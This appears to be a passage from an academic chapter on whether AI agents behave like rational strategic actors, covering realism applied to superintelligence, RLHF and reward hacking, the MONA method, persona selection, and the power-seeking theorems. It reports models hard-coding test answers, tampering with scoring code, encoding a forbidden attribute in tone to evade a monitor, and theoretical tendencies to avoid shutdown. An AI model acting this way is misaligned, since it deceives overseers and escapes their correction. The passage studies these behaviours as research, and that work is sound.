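### Superintelligence and the Geneva Conventions

Few scholars have applied these theories to AI systems as actors in their own right. Bode (2024) reviews the field in *AI Technologies and International Relations* and finds that it concentrates on the balance of power, disinformation, governance and ethics, which are mostly questions about what people and governments do with AI. Bode also describes newer work on which actors matter, but there is no established body of research comparing an AI agent's choices with a state's.

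Carayannis and Draper (2022), in *Optimising peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty*, are among the few to apply an account of rationality from international relations directly to AI. They worry that a superintelligence might go to war on its own behalf to dominate the world, and propose a treaty in which states would renounce war. They use Mantilla's conforming instrumentalism to model how a superintelligence would regard this treaty. It might take the treaty as evidence that peace is one of humanity's central values. If it saw itself as a member of the international community, it might also want to avoid the stigma of breaking the rules. They suggest studying whether a young superintelligence should be invited to sign. Carayannis (2023) uses the same theory in a chapter on the proposed treaty.

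Mantilla's evidence supports only part of this argument. The officials he studied already belonged to a society whose opinion mattered to them, and Carayannis and Draper offer no evidence that a superintelligence would care about its standing in the same way. They admit that there would probably be little hope for much of humanity if a superintelligence thought like a pure realist. Its reason for conforming also matters. If it obeys the treaty because it needs human cooperation, it has less reason to obey as it becomes more powerful, whereas if it obeys because this is what a member of the community does, it may continue even when it no longer needs anyone's help. Conforming instrumentalism allows for both motives, so we can't use it to predict which to expect.

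*Instrumental succession* takes a more realist view, drawing on biology. It calls self-preservation the most fundamental instrumental drive, overriding all others, and says that this is inarguably true of living organisms but remains to be seen for AI. The claim about living organisms is too strong. Pacific salmon swim upstream to spawn and then die, because natural selection favours animals that reproduce, even when doing so kills them.

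### Realism's assumptions applied to AI agents

Current AI agents operate under human authority, whereas states live in anarchy, with no higher authority to settle their disputes. Developers can stop, retrain or withdraw an agent, and users can take away its access to tools. An assistant that fails to get a meeting room can ask the office manager to settle the matter. Offensive realism therefore applies best to a system that has already escaped human authority, so it can't by itself explain why a system would escape. A realist could reply that authority is a matter of degree. If an agent can act without its developers noticing, or can prevent them from responding, their formal power over it may make little difference.

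Fearon's account could apply to agents still under human control, because it requires only that the parties can't rely on each other's promises. Suppose developers tell an agent that they won't retrain it if it admits to having goals they didn't intend. No court would hold them to this promise. If the agent values those goals and expects to lose any chance to protect them, its position resembles that of the declining state. It might act against its developers now, even though both sides would prefer a deal they could trust.

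Mearsheimer assumes that survival is a state's primary goal, but in the usual argument about AI it is only an instrumental goal, which an agent gives up when something else works better. Suppose the office assistant has an 80% chance of completing its task, and a newer model that would pursue the same goal has a 95% chance. If the assistant cares only about the task, it should hand the work over and let someone switch it off. In this case the assistant is more like the firm that profits from a merger than like Mearsheimer's state. It is also unclear what would count as an AI agent's survival. The running program could stop while a copy of the model remained on another computer, or the model could keep running after retraining had changed its goals. An agent that wanted to survive might protect the running program, the model or its goals, and would behave differently depending on which one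 it cared about.

Mearsheimer's argument needs states to assume the worst about one another's intentions, but Slenzok points out that this doesn't follow from their being uncertain about them. Canadians can't be certain that the United States won't invade, but he thinks they have good reason to believe that it won't any time soon. Mearsheimer also says that rational states consider other states' preferences, which they could hardly do if they knew nothing about them. For AI agents and the people around them, uncertainty about intentions will vary a great deal. Developers can test a model thousands of times and examine its internal workings, which no state can do to a foreign government. But a capable agent might recognise a test and hide its goals, for the same reason that Fearon's states bluff. Two copies of a model might predict each other very well but be unable to predict what their developers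 will decide next month.

Realists also treat each state as a single actor. Slenzok criticises this because politicians and interest groups often use foreign policy for their own benefit. Copies of a model have no careers or bank accounts of their own, so in that respect they may be more unified than a government. But a single model can run as thousands of office assistants at once, each working for a different user. If the actor is the individual assistant, its ends may last only as long as its task, in which case there is no long-lived power-seeker for realism to describe. If the actor is the model as a whole, something has to make its copies work toward a common end. Similarity isn't enough, because two identical assistants that are each trying to book the last free room for their own user are in conflict.

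## How training shapes the way language-model agents choose actions

Copies of an AI office assistant that work for different users share the same weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to text. Most of what the copies have in common as decision-makers comes from those weights. Developers shape a language model's dispositions by choosing its training data and rewards. They do not write its goals into it as a formula, the way programmers write a chess engine's scoring rule. The resulting dispositions may or may not be those of an expected-utility maximiser.

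### One decision, step by step

Suppose the user asks the assistant for the meeting room at three o'clock, when the colleague has it booked. The software that runs the model first assembles a text called the context, which contains the developer's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the user's request and a record of what has happened so far. The model uses the context to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The software picks one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the context and runs the model again.

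The assistant writes some reasoning token by token, perhaps noting that the room is taken and that the colleague might agree to swap. It then writes a tool call, a line in a fixed format that the software recognises and carries out, for instance by sending the colleague a message. Her answer enters the context as more text. The loop continues until the assistant replies to the user instead of writing another tool call.

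The reasoning influences the action because everything in the context affects the probabilities of what comes next. Suppose that in 80% of runs the assistant's reasoning starts with the colleague, and the assistant cancels her booking in 5% of those runs. In the other 20%, the reasoning starts with the user's deadline, and the assistant cancels in 40% of those runs. Overall, it cancels in 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 12% of runs.

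None of these steps has to involve a utility. The model's probabilities measure how likely a piece of text is to come next, not how good the results would be. The assistant might write out an expected-utility calculation, which would probably make it more likely to choose the option that scores highest, but the calculation would affect the choice in the same way as any other text in the context. Something like a search for the best outcome could also take place inside the network, where it is hard to observe, but the loop doesn't require one.

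The as-if reading doesn't require a utility function inside the agent either, only choices that fit one. An assistant that cancels in 12% of runs fits imperfectly, because a maximiser given the same options always makes the same choice unless it is indifferent. Economists who find similar variation among shoppers often treat it as noise around a stable preference. This approach works for the assistant only if the 12% stays about the same when someone rewords the request without changing the stakes.

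### Three stages of training

Training starts with text prediction. The model processes a huge collection of documents and learns to give a high probability to each token that actually comes next, by minimising the loss

L = −Σ log P(*xₜ* | *x*₁, …, *xₜ*₋₁)

Here *xₜ* is the token at position *t*. If the model gives the right token a probability of 50%, that token adds 0.69 to the loss, and at 90% it adds 0.11. Since the documents already exist, the model can't lower its loss by changing anything in the world. It learns to continue text as its many kinds of writers would, including strategists who weigh consequences, clerks who follow procedures and novelists who write about scheming robots. A model with only this training can imitate any of their ways of choosing, depending on the context.

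Next comes instruction and preference training. Developers have the model imitate examples of good answers to requests. People or other AI models then compare pairs of answers, and a separate reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. In a common version of the method, the developers then adjust the language model to maximise

E[*r*(*x*, *y*)] − β × KL(π, π₀)

where *r*(*x*, *y*) is the reward model's score for answer *y* to request *x*. The KL term measures how far the model's policy π has moved from π₀, its policy before this step, and β sets the size of the penalty for moving. This stage optimises approval of answers. It can leave a model disposed to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, but also disposed to tell people what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy.

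Reinforcement learning on task outcomes is the stage that most resembles the maximiser model. Developers set a task with a result they can check, such as a program that must pass certain tests, let the model go through many rounds of the loop, and reward it at the end. In a simple version, the weights θ change after each attempt according to

Δθ ∝ (*R* − *b*) × ∇ log π(attempt)

*R* is the attempt's reward, *b* is the average reward, and the last term is the direction to move the weights to make the attempt more likely. Attempts that do better than average therefore become more likely, and the others less likely.

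Suppose the office assistant starts training by asking 90% of the time and cancelling 10% of the time, and receives a reward of 1 whenever it gets the room. At the usual odds, asking earns 0.70 on average and cancelling earns 0.95, so the overall average is 0.725. Cancelling earns 0.225 more than this average and asking earns 0.025 less, so training moves the assistant toward cancelling. If the developers deduct 0.3 for overriding a colleague, cancelling earns only 0.65 and training moves the assistant toward asking. These numbers determine how training changes the assistant, but the assistant may never represent them, and afterwards it may cancel or ask out of something like habit. Earlier training matters too, because an assistant that never tries cancelling can't earn a reward for it.

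### Is reward the agent's goal?

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argued that an agent trained in this way generally won't want reward. In the update rule above, *R* determines how the weights change, but the agent need not think about *R* when it acts. Turner imagines a trainer who presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever computations led the robot to do this, and these are probably about rubbish and bins. If the robot later works out what the button does, it has no particular reason to press it. It may even have a reason not to, since rewarding itself for pressing the button could weaken its motivation to put rubbish in bins.

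Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. He rejects the argument that because training selects for high reward, it must produce such agents. Evolution selected for reproductive fitness, yet few people make fitness their goal. Selecting for reward selects equally for anything that always accompanies it. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a certain object, and that object is the only red thing around, training favours agents that seek red things as much as it favours agents that seek reward.

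The essay covers policy-gradient methods, which include the update rule above. The forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports an objection by the writer Gwern that reward is the target of a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. This is plausible for a method such as value iteration, which calculates the expected future reward from each situation and then picks the action with the highest total. In such an agent, expected reward does serve as a utility function.

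Turner also now considers reward-seeking in language models more likely than he did in 2022. His original argument assumed that an agent would develop other interests before it learned what reward was, but a language model has already read about reward, and about AI systems that seek it, before reinforcement learning begins. If its reasoning mentions the grader early in training and the attempt succeeds, training may strengthen that way of thinking. Turner still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce reward-seeking spontaneously, and some evidence supports him. When researchers at Anthropic trained a Claude model on tasks it could game and then gave it access to the code that computed its reward, it rewrote that code in well under 1% of trials.

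Turner's argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks that reward is an agent's goal by definition. But it weakens the maximiser model less than it may seem to, since a robot that would do anything for a tidy room is still a maximiser. If he is right, forecasters can't infer an agent's utility function from its reward function, and have to work out the utility function some other way before they predict anything.

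### Selecting for means that work

Training on outcomes can make an agent very good at getting results even if reward is never one of its goals. The update rule treats equally rewarded attempts alike. A program that solves the problem and a program that contains a list of the expected answers both pass the tests, so both become more likely. A long task has more points at which an unintended method can help, and developers can inspect a smaller share of what the agent did. As training gets better at finding high-reward attempts, it also gets better at finding those that use unintended methods. This argument supports the instrumental-rationality model's claim about means more than its claim that ends stay fixed, because training tends to weaken any scruple that reduces reward.

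*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes reward hacking as getting a high reward in a way the designer would not want if they understood it. Commercial models do this. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, sometimes wrote code that returned the right answers to particular tests without solving the general problem. In June 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported that OpenAI's o3 had tampered with timing or scoring code in some evaluation tasks.

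In these cases the models pursued their assigned tasks by unintended means, so they aren't clear examples of reward optimizers in Turner's sense. A model that hard-codes answers may have acquired the aim of passing tests, or it may just repeat what worked in training. Its written reasoning may not settle the matter. If it writes that a shortcut will "get a higher reward", that could be a loose phrase for doing well, or the model could want the reward as a means to something else.

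### Rewarding each step on an overseer's judgement

Farquhar and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, tested whether a different training method would stop agents from learning hacks that take several steps. At step *i*, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action *aᵢ* that maximises

*r*(*sᵢ*, *aᵢ*) + E[Σ γ^(*j*−*i*) × *r*(*sⱼ*, *aⱼ*)]

where the sum covers all later steps *j*, *s* is the situation at a step, and γ can make distant rewards count for less. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA, drops the sum and favours the action that maximises

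*r*ᴵ(*sᵢ*, *aᵢ*) + *r*ᴬ(*sᵢ*, *aᵢ*)

Here *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to.

Suppose the office assistant discovers that it can relabel the colleague's booking as provisional, which lets anyone cancel it. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives relabelling credit for the 95% chance of a room that follows. Under MONA, the reward for relabelling is only the overseer's rating of that action, perhaps 0.1, while asking the colleague might get 0.8. The overseer can rate relabelling low because she sees no good reason for it, even if she hasn't worked out what the assistant could do with a provisional booking.

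In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. It earned reward for writing valid, correct tests and then for passing them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivially easy, such as tests that all had the same answer. Its measured reward rose, but its programs did badly on separate, high-quality tests. With MONA, it earned less measured reward but wrote better programs, although each step received the same kind of feedback.

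In another experiment, the model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected each one based only on the rewritten version. In the artificial data, the sign of the applicant's cash flow predicted the correct decision 70% of the time, and nationality predicted it every time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning rarely triggered the monitor, yet it scored higher than should have been possible without using nationality. It had learned to encode nationality in the tone of its rewrites, for example by describing a Welsh teacher's finances neutrally and an English teacher's identical finances with suspicion. When the researchers changed only the nationalities on the applications, its performance fell sharply. The MONA model scored about as well as it could without knowing nationality, and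 changing the nationalities did not affect its performance.

The researchers also studied longer tasks in a simple grid world, where an agent earned 1 for each box it pushed into a hole and lost 0.01 for each step it took. The task ended once a camera detected a box going in, but the agent could deliver both boxes by blocking the camera with one of them. If the honest route took 10 steps and blocking the camera took 30, the agent would earn 0.90 for the first and 1.70 for the second. These agents used value iteration, so they did choose by expected reward. With MONA the agent delivered one box, but when the researchers made it optimise over more steps, it learned to block the camera.

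MONA doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step, such as writing a program that lists the expected answers. It also fails if the overseer's approval depends on results. When the researchers based approval on how a frozen copy of the model decided the loan, the hidden signals returned. MONA may also reduce performance, because the model won't learn strategies whose value the overseer can't see. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players thought it looked like a blunder until after the game. The researchers don't recommend MONA for today's systems. Their language-model tasks had only two steps, and in the coding experiment they told the model to be a bad programmer so that it would have room to improve.

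We can still describe a MONA agent as maximising the immediate reward and approval for its current step. But training gives it no incentive to set up later steps in ways the overseer wouldn't endorse. Bostrom expected more intelligent agents to be more likely to recognise their instrumental reasons. In these experiments, with the underlying model held fixed, whether an agent acted on such reasons depended on how far back training assigned credit for success.

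The loan experiment also showed how much earlier training matters. The researchers once accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality. The model still hid nationality in its tone instead of mentioning it openly. Farquhar and colleagues think the model's existing tendency not to mention nationality limited what reinforcement learning could discover. They also accept that a model might pursue hacks its reinforcement learning never encouraged if developers give it a character.

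### Completing a familiar pattern

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, offer a theory of choice without utilities or rewards. It is mainly a theory of people, whom they model as having something like a language model in their brains. A person observes a situation, recalls relevant memories and then does whatever best continues the pattern. Suppose Alice sees an apple and a banana, and recalls that she is hungry and likes apples. The likely continuation is that she eats the apple. If she also recalls that her friend Bob asked her to save him the apple, she probably eats the banana. She doesn't need to recall that she shouldn't eat the plate, because the network in her brain already contains this common sense.

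Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) propose in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* that people reach decisions by answering a series of questions. These can be the questions in March and Olsen's logic of appropriateness: what kind of situation is this, what kind of person am I, and what does such a person do? They can also be an economist's questions: what are the options, what would follow from each, and which has the highest expected value? On this theory, calculating expected value is a practice that people learn and some communities enforce. For example, a journal may reject an economist's paper for ignoring the axioms of expected utility, and a manager who can't produce a cost-benefit analysis may get into trouble.

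In this theory, a goal is part of the context. If a network trained on business writing is given the goal of maximising quarterly profits, it produces the sort of action that such writing associates with that goal. A maximiser with the same goal would take any action that raised profits, including ones no manager has considered. Leibo and colleagues therefore give us reason to expect an agent to pursue a goal in customary ways, and to be less inventive about means than the maximiser model predicts.

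Leibo and colleagues apply a similar idea to the Hadza, a people in Tanzania who make very effective hunting bows. In the research they cite, the bow makers didn't know about some of the trade-offs in bow design, and most justified their choices by saying that this was the Hadza way or what the elders had taught them. An observer could still describe them as solving an engineering problem. This is good evidence that effective means can come from tradition without anyone calculating them. But a maker who doesn't know why a design works may struggle when the materials change.

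Leibo and colleagues admit that theories based on reward can account for the same facts, but argue that theirs is simpler because it doesn't need a utility function specified from outside. It also allows preferences to change. Someone who grows up with rock music comes to think of herself as a person who likes rock, which makes her more likely to choose it. But the theory isn't obviously simpler, because the network that completes the patterns has billions of parameters and can produce almost any behaviour. The learned patterns, like a utility function, predict behaviour only if we specify in advance what they are, and we must also specify which ones the context will bring up.

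One way to test the theory is to change the assistant's role while keeping the options, odds and stakes the same. The theory predicts that the assistant will choose differently when the context describes it as a junior secretary than when it describes it as a fixer who gets things done, whereas an agent with a fixed utility function would choose the same way in both cases. Leibo and colleagues also think that norms absorbed into the network usually prevail over rules and arguments in the context. An assistant trained to respect bookings might therefore keep asking even after reading a sound argument for cancelling. They expect long reasoning to sometimes make choices worse, while a maximiser should generally choose better with more time to think. They cite experiments in which people who were good with numbers used that skill to explain away data that conflicted with their politics.

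The theory is weakest on recent training. OpenAI had already released o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering, when Leibo and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the most powerful AI systems had learned to imitate human language and had not emerged from reinforcement learning. Other developers soon trained models the same way. Pattern completion can still describe how such a model produces each token, but reinforcement learning changes which patterns it completes. The Gemini model that hid nationality in its tone was using a method that training had rewarded, regardless of the text it had been trained on earlier.

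### A trained character

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that a model learns to simulate many characters while it is trained to predict text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, a user is talking to something like a character in a story. Developers shape this character deliberately. According to RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training*, Anthropic first included character training in its process with Claude 3, and researchers checked how each trait changed the model's behaviour.

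Some of the best evidence for the account comes from cases where training had much wider effects than expected. *Anthropic Proposes Persona Selection Model to Explain AI Assistant Behavior* (2026), a summary of the work, describes models that became generally malicious after training on harmful code, but not when the examples included requests for such code. A character who slips security holes into a stranger's program is probably malicious in other ways, while one who writes insecure code because a teacher asked for an example is being helpful. Another summary, *Anthropic (2026) The Persona Selection Model*, reports that training Claude to cheat on coding tasks also led it to engage in sabotage and express a desire for world domination.

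The maximiser model doesn't predict these results. The harmful code was much the same whether or not someone had asked for it, and a model that had acquired only the goal of producing such code, or of passing tests, would have no reason to talk about ruling the world unless that helped. The idea of a character suggested which other behaviours would change along with the cheating, although a defender of the maximiser model may be right to say that training changed the model's utility function in each case. That idea also suggests that rewarding cancelled bookings could make the office assistant less considerate in tasks unrelated to rooms.

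A model can also drift from its trained character during use. *Large language models can drift from helpful personas to harmful ones* describes research by Christina Lu and colleagues, who found a direction in a model's internal activity, the "assistant axis", that tracks how closely the model keeps to that character. Long or emotionally charged conversations can bring out less helpful traits, and the researchers developed a way to correct the drift. An agent whose ends shift with the tone of a conversation doesn't fit the claim that ends stay fixed, though it might still plan competently for whatever ends its current character pursues.

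In its own summary of the *persona selection model*, Anthropic is confident that the account captures an important part of how current assistants behave, but less confident that it is complete. It is an open question whether later training only refines the Assistant or also gives the model goals outside that character. One would expect such goals to appear in reinforcement learning on long tasks, since it rewards results whether or not they suit the character. If the office assistant is considerate in conversation but relabels bookings when it works alone for hours, a forecast based on its character will fail for long, unsupervised work, where people most need one.

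## What the power-seeking theorems prove

Some researchers have tried to predict what an agent will do by counting possible goals, which requires much less knowledge of the agent than predicting from its trained character. If most of the goals an agent could have would lead it to avoid shutdown, they reason, we should expect it to avoid shutdown unless training has given it one of the exceptions. Omohundro and Bostrom had argued informally that the same means serve many goals. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) formalised this idea, proving that most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open in many environments where shutdown or destruction would close them off. Turner later wrote the essay arguing that reward is not usually a trained agent's goal.

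### States, rewards and optimal policies

The theorems are about Markov decision processes, a standard model of an agent that makes a series of choices. Such a process has finite sets of states and actions. A transition function gives the probability of each next state when the agent takes a given action in a given state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. A reward function *R* assigns a number to each state.

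In a model of the office assistant's work, a state might record who has each room, whether the colleague has replied and whether the assistant is running. Shutdown would be a terminal state, which no action can leave. The model also assumes that the agent always knows which state it is in. A real assistant sees only the text in its context, so it may not know that the colleague has just walked into the room.

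If an agent starts in state *s*₀ and follows a policy, its value is the expected sum of its discounted rewards:

E[Σ γ*ᵗ* × *R*(*sₜ*)]

Here *sₜ* is the state at step *t*, and the discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much weight future rewards get. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about 35% as much as the same reward received immediately, and at γ = 0.99 about 90% as much. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value from any state. An agent that follows an optimal policy maximises expected utility, where the utility of a course of events is its discounted sum of rewards.

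### Power as average success

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. To measure how much power an agent has in a state *s*, they imagine drawing its reward function at random from some distribution D, and ask how well it could do from there on average. Let V(*R*, *s*, γ) be the value of an optimal policy from *s* when the reward function is *R*. Then

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V(*R*, *s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

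The expectation E averages over the reward functions in D. Subtracting *R*(*s*) leaves out the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer control. The weights on the remaining rewards are γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ / (1 − γ). Multiplying by (1 − γ) / γ therefore turns the total into an average reward per step. Without this factor, power would usually grow without limit as γ approached 1.

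Suppose the rewards of states under D are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. A shut-down agent stays in one state forever, so its power is the average reward of a single state, 0.5. An agent that can move to any of three final states, and stay there, can pick the best one. Its power is the average of the largest of three such rewards, 0.75.

This definition overstates the power of agents that don't know much. There is a policy on which you buy the winning lottery ticket, but you don't have the power to win the lottery in any useful sense. Turner and colleagues therefore also describe a version that uses the best policy the agent knows about. In both versions, power is an agent's ability to reach its own goals, not control over other people. Thorstad (2026) points out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that an agent could seek power in this sense because it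 wants to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales.

### The two theorems

The theorems compare states by the options they offer. A visit distribution records how much discounted time the agent will spend in each state if it follows a given policy, and F(*s*) is the set of all visit distributions available from *s*. F(*s*) contains a copy of F(*s*′) if we can swap the labels of some pairs of states so that every visit distribution in F(*s*′) becomes one in F(*s*). The agent can then do anything from *s* that it can do from *s*′, though perhaps in different states.

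"Most" also has a special meaning here. Each way of reassigning rewards among the states turns a distribution D over reward functions into a permuted version of D. X ≥most Y means that, for every D, at least as many permuted versions make X greater than Y as make Y greater than X. D may also give probability 1 to a single reward function, and then the permuted versions are permutations of that function.

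Turner and colleagues prove two main results, which hold for every discount rate:

- A state that offers more options tends to give the agent more power. In symbols, POWER(*s*, γ) ≥most POWER(*s*′, γ) whenever F(*s*) contains a copy of F(*s*′).
- Keeping options open tends to be optimal. Let F(*s*, *a*) contain the visit distributions of policies that take action *a* in state *s*, and let P(*s*, *a*, γ) be the probability that *a* is optimal in *s* when we draw the reward function from D. If F(*s*, *a*) contains a copy of F(*s*, *a*′), and the agent can reach the states that lie behind *a* and *a*′ only by taking those actions in *s*, then P(*s*, *a*, γ) ≥most P(*s*, *a*′, γ).

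The proofs pair each reward function that makes *a*′ better than *a* with one that makes *a* better than *a*′. Swapping the rewards of the matched states produces the second function from the first. Different reward functions have different partners, so those that favour *a*′ can't be in the majority.

Turner and colleagues show that leading to more power doesn't always make an action more likely to be optimal. In one of their examples, one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and the other to a state with power 2/3, yet the first is optimal only a third of the time, because the more powerful state is a detour for most reward functions.

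### One shutdown state and three other endings

Suppose an agent can choose to stop or continue. Stopping leads to a shutdown state. Continuing leads to a junction, from which the agent can go to any of three final states and stay there. We draw each state's reward independently from the same continuous distribution and ignore timing, so only the reward of the state where the agent ends up matters. Ties have probability zero, and each of the four final states, including shutdown, is equally likely to have the highest reward. Continuing is therefore optimal three times in four, whatever the shape of the distribution.

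We can reach the same answer by permuting a single reward function. If shutdown is worth 10 and the other three endings are worth 6, 3 and 0, an optimal agent shuts down. There are 24 ways to assign these four numbers to the four endings, and in 18 of them the 10 goes to an ending other than shutdown, so an optimal agent continues.

Timing matters if the agent discounts the future. At γ = 0 it would care only about the next state, so it would compare shutdown with the junction, and each would be better half the time. The theorems that hold for every discount rate also require the matched options to have the same timing, and few realistic environments meet that condition. Turner and colleagues therefore prove a further version for agents that maximise their long-run average reward, the limit as γ approaches 1. That version covers the small case, and they use it to conclude that optimal agents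 tend to avoid shutdown. In the video game Pac-Man, a player about to be caught by a ghost faces one "game over" state in one direction and thousands of possible long-run outcomes in the others. Most reward functions therefore make it optimal to avoid the ghost, though few of them resemble the game's usual score.

The result also applies to endings other than shutdown. By the same count, each of the three other endings is best only a quarter of the time. Similarly, a robot will tend not to stay forever at any particular spot in a room. It may still pass through that spot on its way somewhere else, but it can't pass through shutdown, so it has to avoid shutdown altogether if another ending is best. The theorems also predict some harmless caution. An optimal agent will tend not to smash a vase straight away, because a broken vase leaves it with fewer options.

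Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents that care enough about the future will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They don't prove this, and they say they don't yet understand when seeking power would take power away from other agents. As Thorstad notes, an argument for human disempowerment needs much more than a preference for keeping options open.

### A closed region full of sheep

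Thorstad asks what would happen if designers replaced the shutdown state with a large closed region, which he calls Dreamland. The agent can move between any two states in Dreamland in one step, but it can never leave. Each state could represent some harmless internal activity, such as counting sheep. Suppose Dreamland has nine states and there are still three final states outside it. Each of the twelve is equally likely to have the highest reward, so entering Dreamland is optimal nine times in twelve. The agent now favours the closed region by three to one, the same margin by which it avoided shutdown before.

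A defender of the theorems could accept this result, but then building Dreamland and telling the agent about it would be a simple fix for the danger. The defender could instead say that a sophisticated agent would notice how similar the states in Dreamland are and value them all about equally. Thorstad has some sympathy for this answer but thinks it means abandoning the counting argument. If nine states can count as little more than one, we can't infer much from the fact that shutdown is a single state.

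The defender should probably give the second answer. A robot that collects coins finds none in Dreamland, so all nine states there are worth the same to it. If those nine states share one reward, there are again four independent rewards, and the best ending lies outside Dreamland three times in four. However, the states outside can be alike too. Suppose they differ only in which of three meeting rooms the office assistant has booked, and its user doesn't mind which. Then they also share one reward, and the best ending is as likely to lie inside Dreamland as outside it.

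So we can't count the endings until we know which differences between them matter to the agent. A defender can reasonably say that people train agents for goals about rooms, coins or proofs, and that these vary far more in the outside world than in Dreamland. This is a good reason to expect such agents to stay out of Dreamland, but it relies on assumptions about their goals. The theorems were appealing because they seemed to need hardly any such assumptions.

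### What permutations say about one agent

Thorstad's other main objection is that we can't use facts about permuted reward functions to predict how a given agent will act. An agent that values shutdown at 3 and every other state at 2 or less will shut itself down, even though most permutations of its values would lead it to a different state.

The most natural reply is that such an agent is lucky. Slightly different training might have given it one of the permuted reward functions, and if we train many agents, many of them will have one. Thorstad answers with an example from his own values. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two values would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail at −150 and murder at −500 gives 24 permutations, of which 18 favour a crime, yet the longer list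 of crimes makes him no more likely to commit one. His upbringing didn't pick his values at random from their permutations, and he thinks reasonable training wouldn't do so either for an AI system that can learn values reasonably well.

An earlier version of the paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024), called a related weakness designer neutrality. The theorems assume almost nothing about the people who build the agent, but we want to know what will happen given the choices those people are likely to make. Turner and colleagues accept that some permutations may be more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They reply that it may still be hard to specify one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

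That answer is plausible, because many ordinary tasks give an agent a reason to keep running. A developer who rewards the office assistant for booking rooms, and doesn't think about shutdown, has chosen a reward function under which staying on usually helps. But this conclusion comes from looking at the task, and it would be just as convincing if most permutations of the reward function favoured shutdown.

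Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár have tried to improve the count by considering the effects of training. They include only goals that fit the rewards an agent received in training, and ask which actions would best serve those goals in a new situation. For example, if the assistant never faced shutdown in training, its rewards leave open how much it values being shut down. Permuting only the values that training left open is much more reasonable than permuting all of them. It still requires assuming that training doesn't favour some of the remaining goals over others. That assumption may not hold, because a model that has learned to be considerate in other tasks may be more likely to accept an instruction to stop.

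Thorstad's example doesn't show that advanced systems will be safe either. He says a superintelligence would need far less than perfect moral learning to conclude that eliminating itself was better than disempowering humanity. But an agent, like Häggström's Go player, can understand what people value and remain unmoved by it. Thorstad's objection shows that counting permutations gives us little evidence about what a trained agent will value. For better evidence, we have to study its training and behaviour.

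### Rewards for whole histories

Turner and colleagues attach rewards to states, but an agent might also care how it reached a state. Suppose an agent presses a button three times, choosing red or green each time. If it presses red first, it shuts down and its later presses have no effect. If it presses green first, its next two presses determine which of four final states it reaches. Red therefore leads to one final state and green to four, so if we draw a random utility for each final state, green is the better first press four times in five.

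Now suppose we draw a random utility for each complete record of the buttons pressed. Four records start with red and four start with green, so each button is the better first press half the time, and the tendency to avoid shutdown disappears. The tendency returns if we instead draw a utility for each history of what the agent sees. Red leads to only one such history, in which the screen goes blank, while green leads to four, so green is again better four times in five.

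The even odds depend on the formal model's assumption that a shut-down agent keeps "pressing" buttons that do nothing. If the records ended at shutdown, only one record would start with red. So even when we know exactly what the buttons do, the answer depends on how we describe the things the agent values.

Any behaviour, even a robot's constant twitching, is optimal under some utility function over whole histories. A defender of the theorems can fairly object that nobody trains an agent on an arbitrary list of valued histories, but developers don't choose arbitrary lists of valued states either. They usually reward something simple that an agent can keep earning, such as coins collected or tests passed. An agent that values the total number of coins over its whole history still has a reason to avoid shutdown. A simple rule about histories can also have the opposite effect. If an agent cares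 above all about never having ignored a stop instruction, stopping when told to is optimal, however many other states it could reach by carrying on.

### Agents that don't maximise

Real agents rarely have optimal policies. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, showed that the tendency doesn't require them. They consider any decision-making procedure that takes a parameter θ, such as a utility function, and write *p*(X | θ) for the probability that it chooses an outcome in the set X. Roughly, the procedure is retargetable from A to B if, whenever θ makes it favour A, we can permute θ so that it favours B. If there are *n* such permutations for each θ and they never produce the same result twice, then

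|{θ′ : *p*(B | θ′) > *p*(A | θ′)}| ≥ *n* × |{θ′ : *p*(B | θ′) < *p*(A | θ′)}|

where θ′ ranges over the permuted versions of θ and the vertical bars outside the braces count them. At least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the permuted versions therefore make B at least as likely as A. In the small case with three endings besides shutdown, *n* is 3, which gives the three quarters we found by counting. The 2021 theorems guarantee only half.

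Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with a Pac-Man player who can end up with a ghost, a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes. The table shows how many of the six make the player more likely to end up with a fruit than with the ghost.

| How the player chooses | Fruit more likely | Equally likely | Ghost more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the outcome with the highest utility | 4 | 0 | 2 |
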